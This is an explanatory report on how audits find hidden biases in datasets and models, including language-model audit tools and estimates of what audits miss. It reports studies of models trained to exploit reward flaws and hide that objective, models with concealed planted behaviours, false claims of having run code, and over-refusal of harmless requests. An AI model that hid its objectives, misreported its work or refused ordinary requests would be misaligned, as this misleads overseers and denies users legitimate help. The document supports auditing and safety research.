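Suppose an object's shape and the brightness of the picture each match the correct answer 90% of the time, with independent errors. Swapping the shape and brightness columns in the dataset doesn't change the statistics, so a program that sees only those columns can't tell whether shape is the cause and brightness the shortcut, or the other way round. Whichever feature it relies on, it will be wrong in one of the two cases, and more data of the same kind won't help.

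When a shortcut such as brightness predicts the answer as well as the intended feature does, telling them apart requires more information. Labels for time or place would help if, for example, brightness matched the answer in June but not in December. So would a person who knows that darkness doesn't change whether an object is a bicycle. The same information can help an auditor choose test data, because slice discovery can expose a shortcut only if some test items contradict it.

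### A thousand tests give about fifty false alarms

At the usual 5% significance threshold, testing a thousand groups that have no problem will produce about 50 false alarms. Suppose instead that 20 of the thousand groups have a real problem, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting one (80% power). The audit will flag about 16 real problems and 49 false ones, so about three-quarters of its warnings will be wrong.

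The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.00005. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%, but each test needs more data. To distinguish error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of items needed in each group is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. For one test at 5%, z₁ is 1.96, and for a thousand corrected tests it is 4.06.

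| Error rates to distinguish | One test | Ten tests | A thousand tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 1,160 | 2,090 |
| 10% and 30% | 59 | 100 | 180 |

Cyclists at dusk appear in 2% of street scenes, so collecting 680 of them at random takes about 34,000 scenes, and collecting 2,090 takes more than 100,000. Confirming a failure as large as the detector's would take only about 20 cyclists in each group, even after correcting for a thousand tests. An audit of many groups can therefore find severe failures with fairly little data, but confirming moderate failures in rare groups can require a very large number of scenes.

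A shortlist reduces the number of tests the auditor must correct for. The auditor can search one half of the data freely, choose the ten most suspicious groups, and test only those on the other half. The auditor can also use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported failures. It suits an early search, when checking a false alarm takes only an afternoon. The Bonferroni correction is better when a company would delay a release over a single finding.

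### Changing one attribute at a time

An auditor who suspects a cause can use a generator to make test images that differ only in that respect. Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection*, tested five detectors of artificial faces this way. They used StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion to make four face images for every combination of labels from a list of 25 attributes, such as hair colour, age and make-up.

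One study compared how often a detector recognised faces with and without an attribute while every other label stayed the same. It tested 25 attributes on five detectors with two generators, and applied the Bonferroni correction to account for the 250 tests. Baldness and a lack of make-up each significantly changed the detection rate in eight of the ten detector-generator pairs. Detection rates differed by up to about five percentage points.

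Matching faces on other traits made the tests much more sensitive. When the researchers compared all faces with heavy make-up against all the others, one detector showed no significant difference (p = 0.72), because variation in age, hair and other traits hid the effect. Within matched groups, the difference was clear (p < 0.001).

A generator may change more than its user asks for. When asked for a "bald" face, it might also make the person older or change the lighting, and the auditor would then mistake the effect of age or lighting for an effect of baldness. Lamsaf and colleagues also compared their results with those from real celebrity photographs. The biases generally appeared there too, though the pattern varied between detectors.

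This method can test only attributes that somebody has chosen, but AI agents can now choose some of them. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that proposes several explanations for a classifier's behaviour, runs experiments and revises the explanations before reporting a bias, such as a dog classifier giving higher scores to white dogs. The agent can also follow up surprising results, which a fixed list of tests cannot do.

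### Synthetic test data can assume a bias away

Synthetic test data repeat the generator's omissions, but they can also cause a subtler problem when auditors use them because they lack real records.

*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that wants to check its lending model for racial bias but doesn't record race. The bank knows its applicants' occupations, savings and loan outcomes, and a census gives race by occupation. The researchers join the two sources through occupation to create synthetic applicants with all four attributes. In one version, they assume that people in the same occupation have the same distribution of savings and loan outcomes whatever their race.

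That assumption can remove part of the bias the audit is meant to find. Suppose group A has 50 clerks and 90 managers, and group B has 50 clerks and 10 managers. Within each occupation, people in group B have lower savings, so the model approves them less often.

| | Clerks approved | Managers approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, real | 70% | 91% | 83.5% |
| Group B, real | 50% | 81% | 55.2% |
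| Group A, synthetic | 60% | 90% | 79.3% |
| Group B, synthetic | 60% | 90% | 65.0% |

In the synthetic data, both groups have the average approval rate for their occupation, so the gap between the groups falls from 28 points to 14. The remaining gap comes entirely from their different jobs.

Ramineni and colleagues tested their approach on real data about income, criminal reoffending and credit. They split each dataset in two, combined the parts into synthetic data, and compared its fairness measures with those from the complete records. The results were usually close, though less so for age in the credit data. The attributes that linked the two parts may have made the task easier than it would be for a bank. One was family relationship, whose values, such as "husband" and "wife", almost reveal a person's sex. Both parts also came from the same people, whereas a bank's customers may differ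 from the people in a census.

An auditor without complete records can't check the assumption. Ramineni and colleagues suggest that future work could calculate the range of results consistent with both sources. If the range were wide, the bank would at least know that it needs to collect real data.

### Real photographs with detailed labels

In November 2025, Sony AI published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of 10,318 real photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The people consented to this use, received payment, and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. The labels also cover features such as hairstyle, pose, lighting and camera settings.

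Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. Because the dataset recorded hair in detail, Sony's researchers could trace part of this difference to greater variety in hairstyles, which earlier work had overlooked. They also found that a model that answers questions about images sometimes gave stereotyped replies, including "drug dealer" and "sex worker", to neutral questions about a person's job.

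FHIBE lets auditors test many combinations of traits that most real datasets don't label, but it includes only 1,981 people, which limits what they can confirm. Distinguishing an error rate of 15% from one of 10% takes about 680 people in each group, and extra photographs of the same person add less information than photographs of new people. Auditors can therefore make that comparison for only a few broad groups. For a narrow group, such as older women with a particular hairstyle, they could detect only a much larger difference.

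## How can an audit find unexpected behaviour in a language model and trace it to the data?

Slice discovery works because every test item has a correct answer, so an auditor can collect a model's mistakes and group them. Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so the auditor has to search for prompts that produce strange behaviour and then work out which training data caused it. The auditor can test the finished model, whereas the people and AI models in Ye and colleagues' study had to predict a model's behaviour from the data.

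### Separate blocks of data teach accidental rules

Developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant through post-training, which usually combines many datasets. One might teach the model to write code, another to refuse dangerous requests and another to correct false claims. Each dataset also has incidental features, such as a typical wording or layout. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models learn to treat these features as cues for which behaviour to produce. The data include examples of correcting a user but few examples of when not to.

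Their main example is Tülu 3, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which has published all the training data, a mixture of collected and model-written text. One block of about 11,000 prompts teaches the model to challenge mistaken assumptions. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something he didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers say that he didn't invent it. The trained model also wrongly denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It has learned a shortcut, treating the form of the question as a sign that the answer should be a denial.

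Tülu 3 picked up other rules in the same way. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset, and the model sometimes answers formally worded questions about language with code. Several examples contain refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the model refuses to answer harmless questions about that phone. Just 220 examples name Ai2 as the model's developer, and the model sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models too. Someone reading these examples one at a time would find little wrong with most of them.

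Such rules can also distort test scores. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a typesetting code, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. Most of the answers in that dataset use a Python package that Tülu 3 can't run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions, the model used the package 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it made up the results. They also restyled 1,500 reasoning questions to look like Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its performance dropped by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, a comparison model, hardly changed.

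### SURF searches for prompts that trigger a failure

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) needs no access to a model's internals or training data. The auditor writes a rubric that describes a behaviour and when it is inappropriate, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right. The search then has five steps.

1. Start with a list of prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues extracted theirs from Tülu 3's training prompts.
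2. Draw up to five features at random and have a language model write a prompt that combines them. A round usually has 360 prompts.
3. Send the prompts to the model under test, and have a judge model score each reply from 0 to 100 against the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts so far, and give each feature a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that contain it.
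5. Repeat, drawing features in proportion to their weights.

If a feature appears in two kept prompts that scored 90 and 70, its weight is 160, and the program will draw it four times as often as a feature with a weight of 40. Scores usually stop rising after 5 to 15 rounds. Each search tends to settle on its own kind of prompt, so the researchers typically run 15 searches at once. Together, these use between 27,000 and 81,000 synthetic prompts for each behaviour and model.

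The table shows the percentage of the 75 final results that broke the rubric.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Analysis that ignores the user's needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 100 | 85 | 47 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 91 | 39 | 15 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 60 | 13 | 4 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 12 | 52 | 28 | 0 |
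| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 63 | 23 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 88 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 39 | 9 | 32 | 0 |

These are the best finds of a long search, so they don't show how often users encounter the failures. A score of 100 for Sonnet 4.5 means that SURF could easily collect harmless requests that the model refuses. One such request asked for ordinary PHP code and mentioned invoices and vouchers. Tülu 3's scores may be high partly because the prompt features came from its own training data.

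To check that the failures weren't flukes, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine experiments, reworded each one 20 times and collected 100 replies to every version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than for the original wording.

Some failures do depend on wording, though, so an auditor who tries only one or two phrasings can miss them. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." In 20 attempts at each version of a similar question, it always said no to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

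The tests used single messages without the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its own products. Adding those instructions greatly reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them.

### Other searches need different information

SURF can't begin until someone has thought of a kind of failure. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) started from broader categories, such as harmful advice, misinformation and false claims about what the model has done. Their catalogue, from the research organisation Transluce, has over 1,300 patterns of behaviour and 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models. They used two kinds of search. One gradually changes prompts using the model's internals, and the other generates and tests prompts in bulk. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, and a model called Inkling made a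 sexual advance in response to a question about cleaning grout.

A judge model decides whether each reply shows the behaviour by answering a list of yes-or-no questions. An early list for self-harm wrongly counted advice to put ice on the skin, and automated searches tend to exploit such mistakes. People therefore labelled transcripts over several rounds, and a language model revised the questions until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the human labels. The team then collected many more replies to estimate how common each behaviour was. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies to the team's prompts, and others in nearly all of them.

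*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) checked three of the Transluce results with a different method. The Transluce search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on blatant examples of each behaviour, training only a random 5% of a small set of added weights. They then divided the resulting score for the behaviour by the score from training all the added weights. The ratio was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

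A model may need less training to learn something it already does in some situations. If so, an auditor could test for a suspected behaviour by measuring how easily the model learns it, without knowing what triggers it. But a model might also learn to invent code results more easily than to express anger or give drug advice because its safety training works more strongly against the last two. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

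Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, measures how often a model shows one behaviour, which the auditor must describe precisely. A language model studies the description, invents scenarios, plays the user in simulated conversations and scores each conversation from 1 to 10 (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). A conversation that scores at least 7 counts as showing the behaviour. On 40 transcripts, scores from the best judge model had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

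Bloom also distinguished ordinary models from versions with planted quirks in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself just as much as the quirky version. The results depend heavily on which model plays the user. For a quirk that made a model increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, the gap between the quirky and ordinary versions was about six points with most models in that role, but only one point with GPT-5.

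Anthropic's companion tool for open-ended exploration, Petri, needs only instructions for a starting scenario. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make tests harder for models to recognise.

An auditor who has versions of a model from before and after a change can search for differences in behaviour without first naming one to look for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* applies its blind test of proposed differences to three such pairs, at about $0.09 per proposal. On one set of prompts, the method proposed 135 differences for each pair.

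- About 108 survived for a model trained on another model's written reasoning.
- About 41 survived for a model with ten edited facts.
- None survived for a model trained to forget Harry Potter.

The zero is reassuring because it shows that the method doesn't always find something. On a different set of prompts, about 10 of 50 proposals survived for the Harry Potter model. It had become vaguer and less accurate when completing sentences about people and things. The edited model often started writing about the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. A surviving proposal shows only that the two versions differ, so a person still has to decide whether the change is unwanted.

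### TURF traces a failure to training examples

TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) starts with one bad reply and works backwards to the training data. Beforehand, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt in that data and ten of every answer. A program then sorts the prompt descriptions by meaning into 25,000 groups.

Suppose Tülu 3 has answered a formally worded question with unwanted code. One judge describes the reply without seeing the rubric, because a judge that sees it tends to write only that the reply broke the rules. A second judge sees the rubric and picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure, such as "provides extensive code examples". The program finds the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions in the training data and counts how many of the corresponding prompts belong to each group. The suspected trigger is whichever feature of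 the failing prompt has the highest count. In this example it was formal and elaborate vocabulary, with 831 out of 1,000.

The count doesn't account for how common a feature is overall. If 80% of all training prompts were in English, about 800 of the 1,000 matches would probably be in English too, whatever the model had done wrong. A low count can also be informative when the feature is rare. TURF's count was only 212 for the false claims that Ai2 made other models, but only 220 of the dataset's 940,000 examples are about the model's identity.

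Murray and colleagues could check their tracing only for Tülu 3. They had no comparable public data for the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, so the idea that those models' failures have similar causes is an inference. For example, Haiku's rejection of correct sums looks a lot like Tülu 3's rejection of true inventions, but it could have a different cause.

### Influence functions estimate what retraining would show

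TURF finds data that resemble a failure, which doesn't prove that the data caused it. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this the gold-standard definition of influence, but testing every example in Tülu 3's dataset separately would take 940,000 training runs.

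Influence functions, a method from classical statistics that *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reviews, estimate the result from a single trained model:

change in output if example z is removed ≈ (1/n) × g_output · H⁻¹g_z

Here n is the number of training examples, g_z measures how the model's error on z changes with its weights, and g_output measures how the output changes with them. H measures how sharply the average training error curves around the final weights.

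Suppose a simple model predicts the average of its 100 training values, which is 50. If one of the values is 150, removing it lowers the prediction by 1.01, and the formula gives 1.00. But if ten of the values are 150, removing them all lowers the prediction by 11.1, while the ten separate estimates add up to only 10. The formula assumes a tiny change, so it becomes less accurate when an auditor removes a whole block of data. For language models, the estimates have further errors because researchers have to approximate H, which is too large to calculate.

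Even the approximation takes a lot of computation. Scoring 25,000 training documents for a small add-on to a model with 7 billion parameters took about two hours on eight high-end graphics processors. An exact calculation requires a separate backward pass through the entire training run for every output of interest, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). A faster option is a probe, a simple classifier that detects signs of the behaviour in the model's internal activity. *Concept Influence* (2026) found simple probes competitive at filtering unsafe data and 20 times as fast.

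Researchers can check any of these estimates by retraining on random subsets of the data and comparing the predicted outputs with the retrained models' actual outputs, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes. For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimated influence corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data.

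### Removing the data sometimes changes nothing

Retraining gives stronger evidence because the auditor changes the suspected cause and measures the result. Murray and colleagues trained versions of Tülu 3 with different numbers of the false-invention questions. The model became less likely to deny true inventions when they removed those questions, and also when they added questions about true inventions with correct answers. All the versions still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so the model kept the skill it was meant to learn. Leaving out the rest of the block that teaches the model to challenge users also reduced the wrong denials, which suggests that several sets of examples had contributed.

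The results were very different for broader habits. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours of OLMo 3, another Ai2 model, including heavy use of bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 training documents with several methods, removed the 10% or 25% with the highest scores and retrained a small version of the model. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing the same number of documents at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less. Refusal was the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced.

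Rosser and Lee also tested the scoring methods on an even mixture of harmless conversations and risky financial advice, where they beat random removal. A model trained on the full mixture gave harmful answers 18.7% of the time. Removing half the documents at random lowered this to 13.9%. Choosing which half to remove with influence functions lowered it to 12.2%, with a probe to 2.7%, and with a language model that read every document to zero.

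Their best guess is that OLMo 3 had already learned most of the seven behaviours at an earlier stage, whose data included Tülu 3's, and that almost any further training as an assistant brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of them. If that is right, an auditor who examines only the last dataset may be looking in the wrong place. (The experiments used 1% of the usual data for that stage, so full-scale training might respond differently.)

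Filtering has worked for some narrower behaviours. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each planted factual error and retraining the model made it repeat the errors less often. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced a real side effect in OLMo 2, a greater tendency to comply with certain harmful requests, to particular training examples. Retraining without those examples significantly reduced the behaviour.

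### OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins

A company can trace behaviour in its own commercial models because it has the data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits.

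Months later, with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks that did and didn't mention the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for sounding nerdy was higher for answers that mentioned them. The habit spread to replies without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training data reinforced it. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

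Nobody would have written a SURF rubric or a Bloom description for goblins. Comparing how often each word appears in a new model's replies and in its predecessor's could have revealed the change, although someone would still have had to pick it out from many harmless ones. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but doesn't report how a model retrained this way behaved. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins.

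## How can anyone tell what an audit has missed?

OpenAI found its models' habit of mentioning goblins partly because a safety researcher happened to notice a few examples. Otherwise, a check of the models' verbal habits might have found nothing, just as it would for models with no odd habits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't show that the risks are low, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources.

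The value of a clean audit depends on how likely the audit was to find a bias if there was one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a dataset has a serious unknown bias. If the audit would find such a bias 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 9%. If it would find one only 35% of the time, the chance is still 39%. Auditors can't measure this detection rate on unknown biases, but they can measure it on deliberately planted ones.

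### Planting a bias and seeing who finds it

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it. The fourth could only send the model prompts, without access to its weights or training data.

Human teams can't repeat an exercise like this once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead, which let them run the same audit many times with different tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The synthetic training data were either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with ordinary ones,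 or 40,000 documents that described it. Further training taught the models not to admit to the behaviour.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
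| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Many generated openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Many generated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated passages for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The last three tools worked well because a second AI model wrote a wide range of inputs for them. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, it did no better than with chat alone. It often ignored the tools, and in two-thirds of the runs where the text-continuation tool was available, the investigator never used it.

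Behind these averages, success varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the investigator identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. With the Petri transcripts, the figures were 37 and 41. So when an audit with one tool finds nothing, that can be good evidence against one bias but weak evidence against another. The average success rate across all the tools also depended on how the behaviour was planted and concealed in training, ranging from 22.2% for the hardest combination to 51.3% for the easiest.

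Sometimes the investigator had the evidence and misread it. The Petri transcripts clearly described one model becoming more and more enthusiastic during conversations, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the best current models would probably do better. But the investigator was told that every model had a planted behaviour, and it had ten guesses at what it was. The success rates don't measure how many false alarms the investigator would raise about an ordinary model.

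### Planted biases differ from accidental ones

The AuditBench models have learned to hide what they do, which in one respect makes them harder to audit than a model with an accidental bias like the goblins, which were in plain view. In other respects, the planted behaviours are probably easier to find. Each can be described in a single sentence, and the researchers checked that the models displayed it. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, so behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to detect.

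Planted biases in tables of data have a similar problem. Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, present a program that generates synthetic records from equations, such as

R = −βA + random variation

Here R might be a person's income, and A is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. The number β sets the strength of the bias. An auditor could start at β = 0 and raise it until an audit method notices, which would give the smallest bias the method can find. (Baumann and colleagues used the program to study ways of correcting bias, not to score audits.)

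The program can produce four kinds of bias:

- historical bias, where past treatment has made the groups differ
- measurement bias, where a stand-in such as a test score is skewed against one group
- representation bias, where the data contain too few members of a group
- omitted variable bias, where the data lack something relevant

Other researchers have built on it, and *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) bases its synthetic test data on the same process. But all four kinds involve a sensitive attribute that the program's user has named. An auditor who compares the two groups is already checking the right attribute, whereas the cyclist company had no reason to compare riders by time of day.

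An audit's success at finding one kind of planted bias is weak evidence that it will find other kinds. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) injected three kinds of bias into real datasets and tested a measure designed for each. Each measure rose with the bias it was designed for and stayed roughly flat for the other two. An auditor who planted only wrong labels could therefore overrate a measure that detects little else.

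Tests with planted biases also tend to be too simple. *ConceptScope* (2025) criticises earlier methods for finding biases in images because they assume that each class has a single strong bias, usually affecting more than 75% of its examples. A real dataset may have several weak ones. An auditor who finds one fault may also stop looking for others. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on security flaws in software. Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws in C programs when each file had one, but 46% when each had nine.

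The person using an audit method must also not know what was planted. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artificial marks and blurs to image datasets and trained models that relied on them. They tested three types of method for explaining a model's decisions, including maps of the parts of an image that influence the decision. The methods were ineffective for users who didn't know what had been added, especially if it was something like a blurred background. Some maps also suggested that a model was using a shortcut when it wasn't.

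A more realistic exercise would repeat a mistake that developers actually make. Someone could take a varied set of street scenes, apply the daytime timetable to its cyclists, and give the result to auditors who know only what the detector is for. Low sampling temperatures and biased filters would be just as easy to reproduce. But the exercise would cover only mistakes that someone had already discovered.

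### Using the overlap between two auditors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces that use to Eick and colleagues, who treated each inspector's findings as one catch.

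Suppose two auditors examine a dataset separately. One finds 12 biases, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The first auditor found 4 of the second auditor's 10, or 40%. If that auditor finds 40% of all biases, the 12 must be 40% of the total:

12 × 10 / 4 = 30

The auditors have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different biases, so they have missed about 12.

The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small counts, gives (13 × 11 / 5) − 1 = 27.6, with an approximate 95% interval from 18, which would mean the auditors missed nothing, to about 41. The auditors also have to decide which findings match. For example, "misses bicycles in poor light" and "fails on cyclists after sunset" may or may not be the same bias. Counting one fewer match raises the simple estimate from 30 to 40.

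False alarms distort the result too. If the second auditor's list also included five biases that didn't exist, the formula would give 12 × 15 / 4 = 45. Auditors should therefore confirm their findings on new data before comparing lists.

### Shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The calculation assumes that the second auditor is no more likely to find a bias the first one found than any other bias. Suppose a dataset has 30 biases, but neither auditor can detect 15 of them. Each finds 12 of the other 15, and by chance they share about 9.6 on average. The formula gives 12 × 12 / 9.6 = 15, which counts only the biases they could detect. If the auditors specialise in different kinds of bias, they will share few findings and the estimate will be too high.

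Something like the first problem appears in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), a study of AI models auditing real software. With full guidance, three audits by one model found 25 previously unpublished defects, and three by another found 26. Both models found 18 of these, so together they found 33 different defects. The formula estimates a total of about 36, which would mean they missed only about 3. But the study's 24 audits, some of which had less guidance, found 51 in total.

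In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), the true total was known. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents on a test system, with 316 to 353 actions in each run, and repeatedly cut off the components that carried two logs of those actions. The same outage erased records from both logs. An estimate based on their overlap was on average 54 actions too low, and its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro compared the logs with a separate record, the final state of the systems the agents had worked on, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277. (Another 23 runs had technical faults. Counting all of those as failures gives 269 of 300.)

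A bad estimate can look normal. In a simulated test, Theodoro increased the loss of log records by a fifth for actions that the separate record couldn't show. The share of intervals containing the true number fell to 19%, but the intervals were hardly any wider. The only way to judge whether two auditors are independent enough is to look at how they work. Two people who inspect the cyclist company's simulated scenes will both miss the cyclists that the scenes leave out, even if they never talk to each other, but someone working from traffic cameras might find them.

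AI auditors often have similar training, so their agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is right. Anthropic, for example, used other Claude models to investigate Claude Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 automated audit sessions. It also had Claude Opus 4.7, which had helped to review the training transcripts, score how well Opus 4.8 followed the company's written principles. Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might reflect Opus 4.7's biases. It checked whether Opus 4.7 favoured answers labelled as Claude's, but that check can't detect an error the two models share.

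*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier evidence that model judges prefer their own answers, including answers that are wrong. Using judges from several companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such panels provide, and the title gives the result. As an illustration, if the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of 0.44, the average of nine judges' scores is worth

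9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2

independent scores.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a way to correct the judge's totals by having people check some of its verdicts. For example, if a judge flags 4% of replies, and a human-checked sample shows that it catches 60% of bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, the corrected rate of bad replies is (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or about 5.1%. This works only for faults that the human checkers recognise.

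### The Good–Turing estimate

Capture and recapture estimates how many biases remain. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next failure will be of a kind nobody has seen yet:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total number of cases

Turing's estimator uses the kinds of mistake an audit has found only once to estimate what share of future mistakes will be of a kind it hasn't found. Those kinds were nearly missed, so finding many of them suggests that many others were missed altogether. If an auditor sorts 1,000 of a detector's mistakes by cause and 30 causes appear once, about 3% of future mistakes should have a cause that isn't on the list. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) recounts that Alan Turing devised the method while working on the German Enigma code and that I. J. Good published it in 1953.

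*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) applies this to undiscovered software bugs. It simulates a program with 20 bugs, each equally likely to be the next one a user meets. After 25 encounters, the estimated chance of meeting an undiscovered bug averaged 29.3%, and the true chance averaged 27.7%.

That 3% is a share of future cases. It could come from one bias or a hundred, and it doesn't indicate how harmful they are. The proven margin of error is also wide. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that an estimate from 1,000 cases is within about 16 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, though it will usually be much closer.

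The guarantee requires independent cases drawn from the same distribution as the future ones. When the cyclist company's detector misses a real cyclist, it is dusk about 88% of the time. But an auditor who sorted the detector's mistakes in the simulated city by cause might find almost no causes that appeared only once, and conclude that the list of causes was nearly complete.

### Dataset audits have borrowed most of these methods

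Researchers plant biases in datasets and models to measure how well audits find them. But no one seems to have published an attempt to estimate the number of unknown biases in a dataset using capture–recapture or Good–Turing methods, which come from ecology, code-breaking and software inspection. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a recent variation to estimate a language model's unexpressed knowledge rather than its biases.

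Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016) come closest to answering this question in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*. They had crowd workers look for faulty records, such as duplicates and malformed addresses, in real datasets, and estimated how many more an unlimited number of workers would find.

Their first experiment shows why checking a small sample perfectly isn't enough. A list of 858 restaurants produced 367,653 pairs to compare, of which 106 were duplicates. A random 2% of the pairs would contain about two duplicates, so finding one more or one fewer would change the estimated total by 50.

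Standard methods for estimating the number of unseen species were unstable here because they depend heavily on rare finds, and a worker's mistake looks like a rare find. Chung and colleagues got more reliable results by counting how often the majority verdict on a record changed as more workers voted.

They tried to estimate only the number of faulty records that workers would eventually detect. However many workers marked bad records, they would not find the scenes missing from the cyclist company's dataset, because those scenes have no records to mark.

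### What zero failures can show

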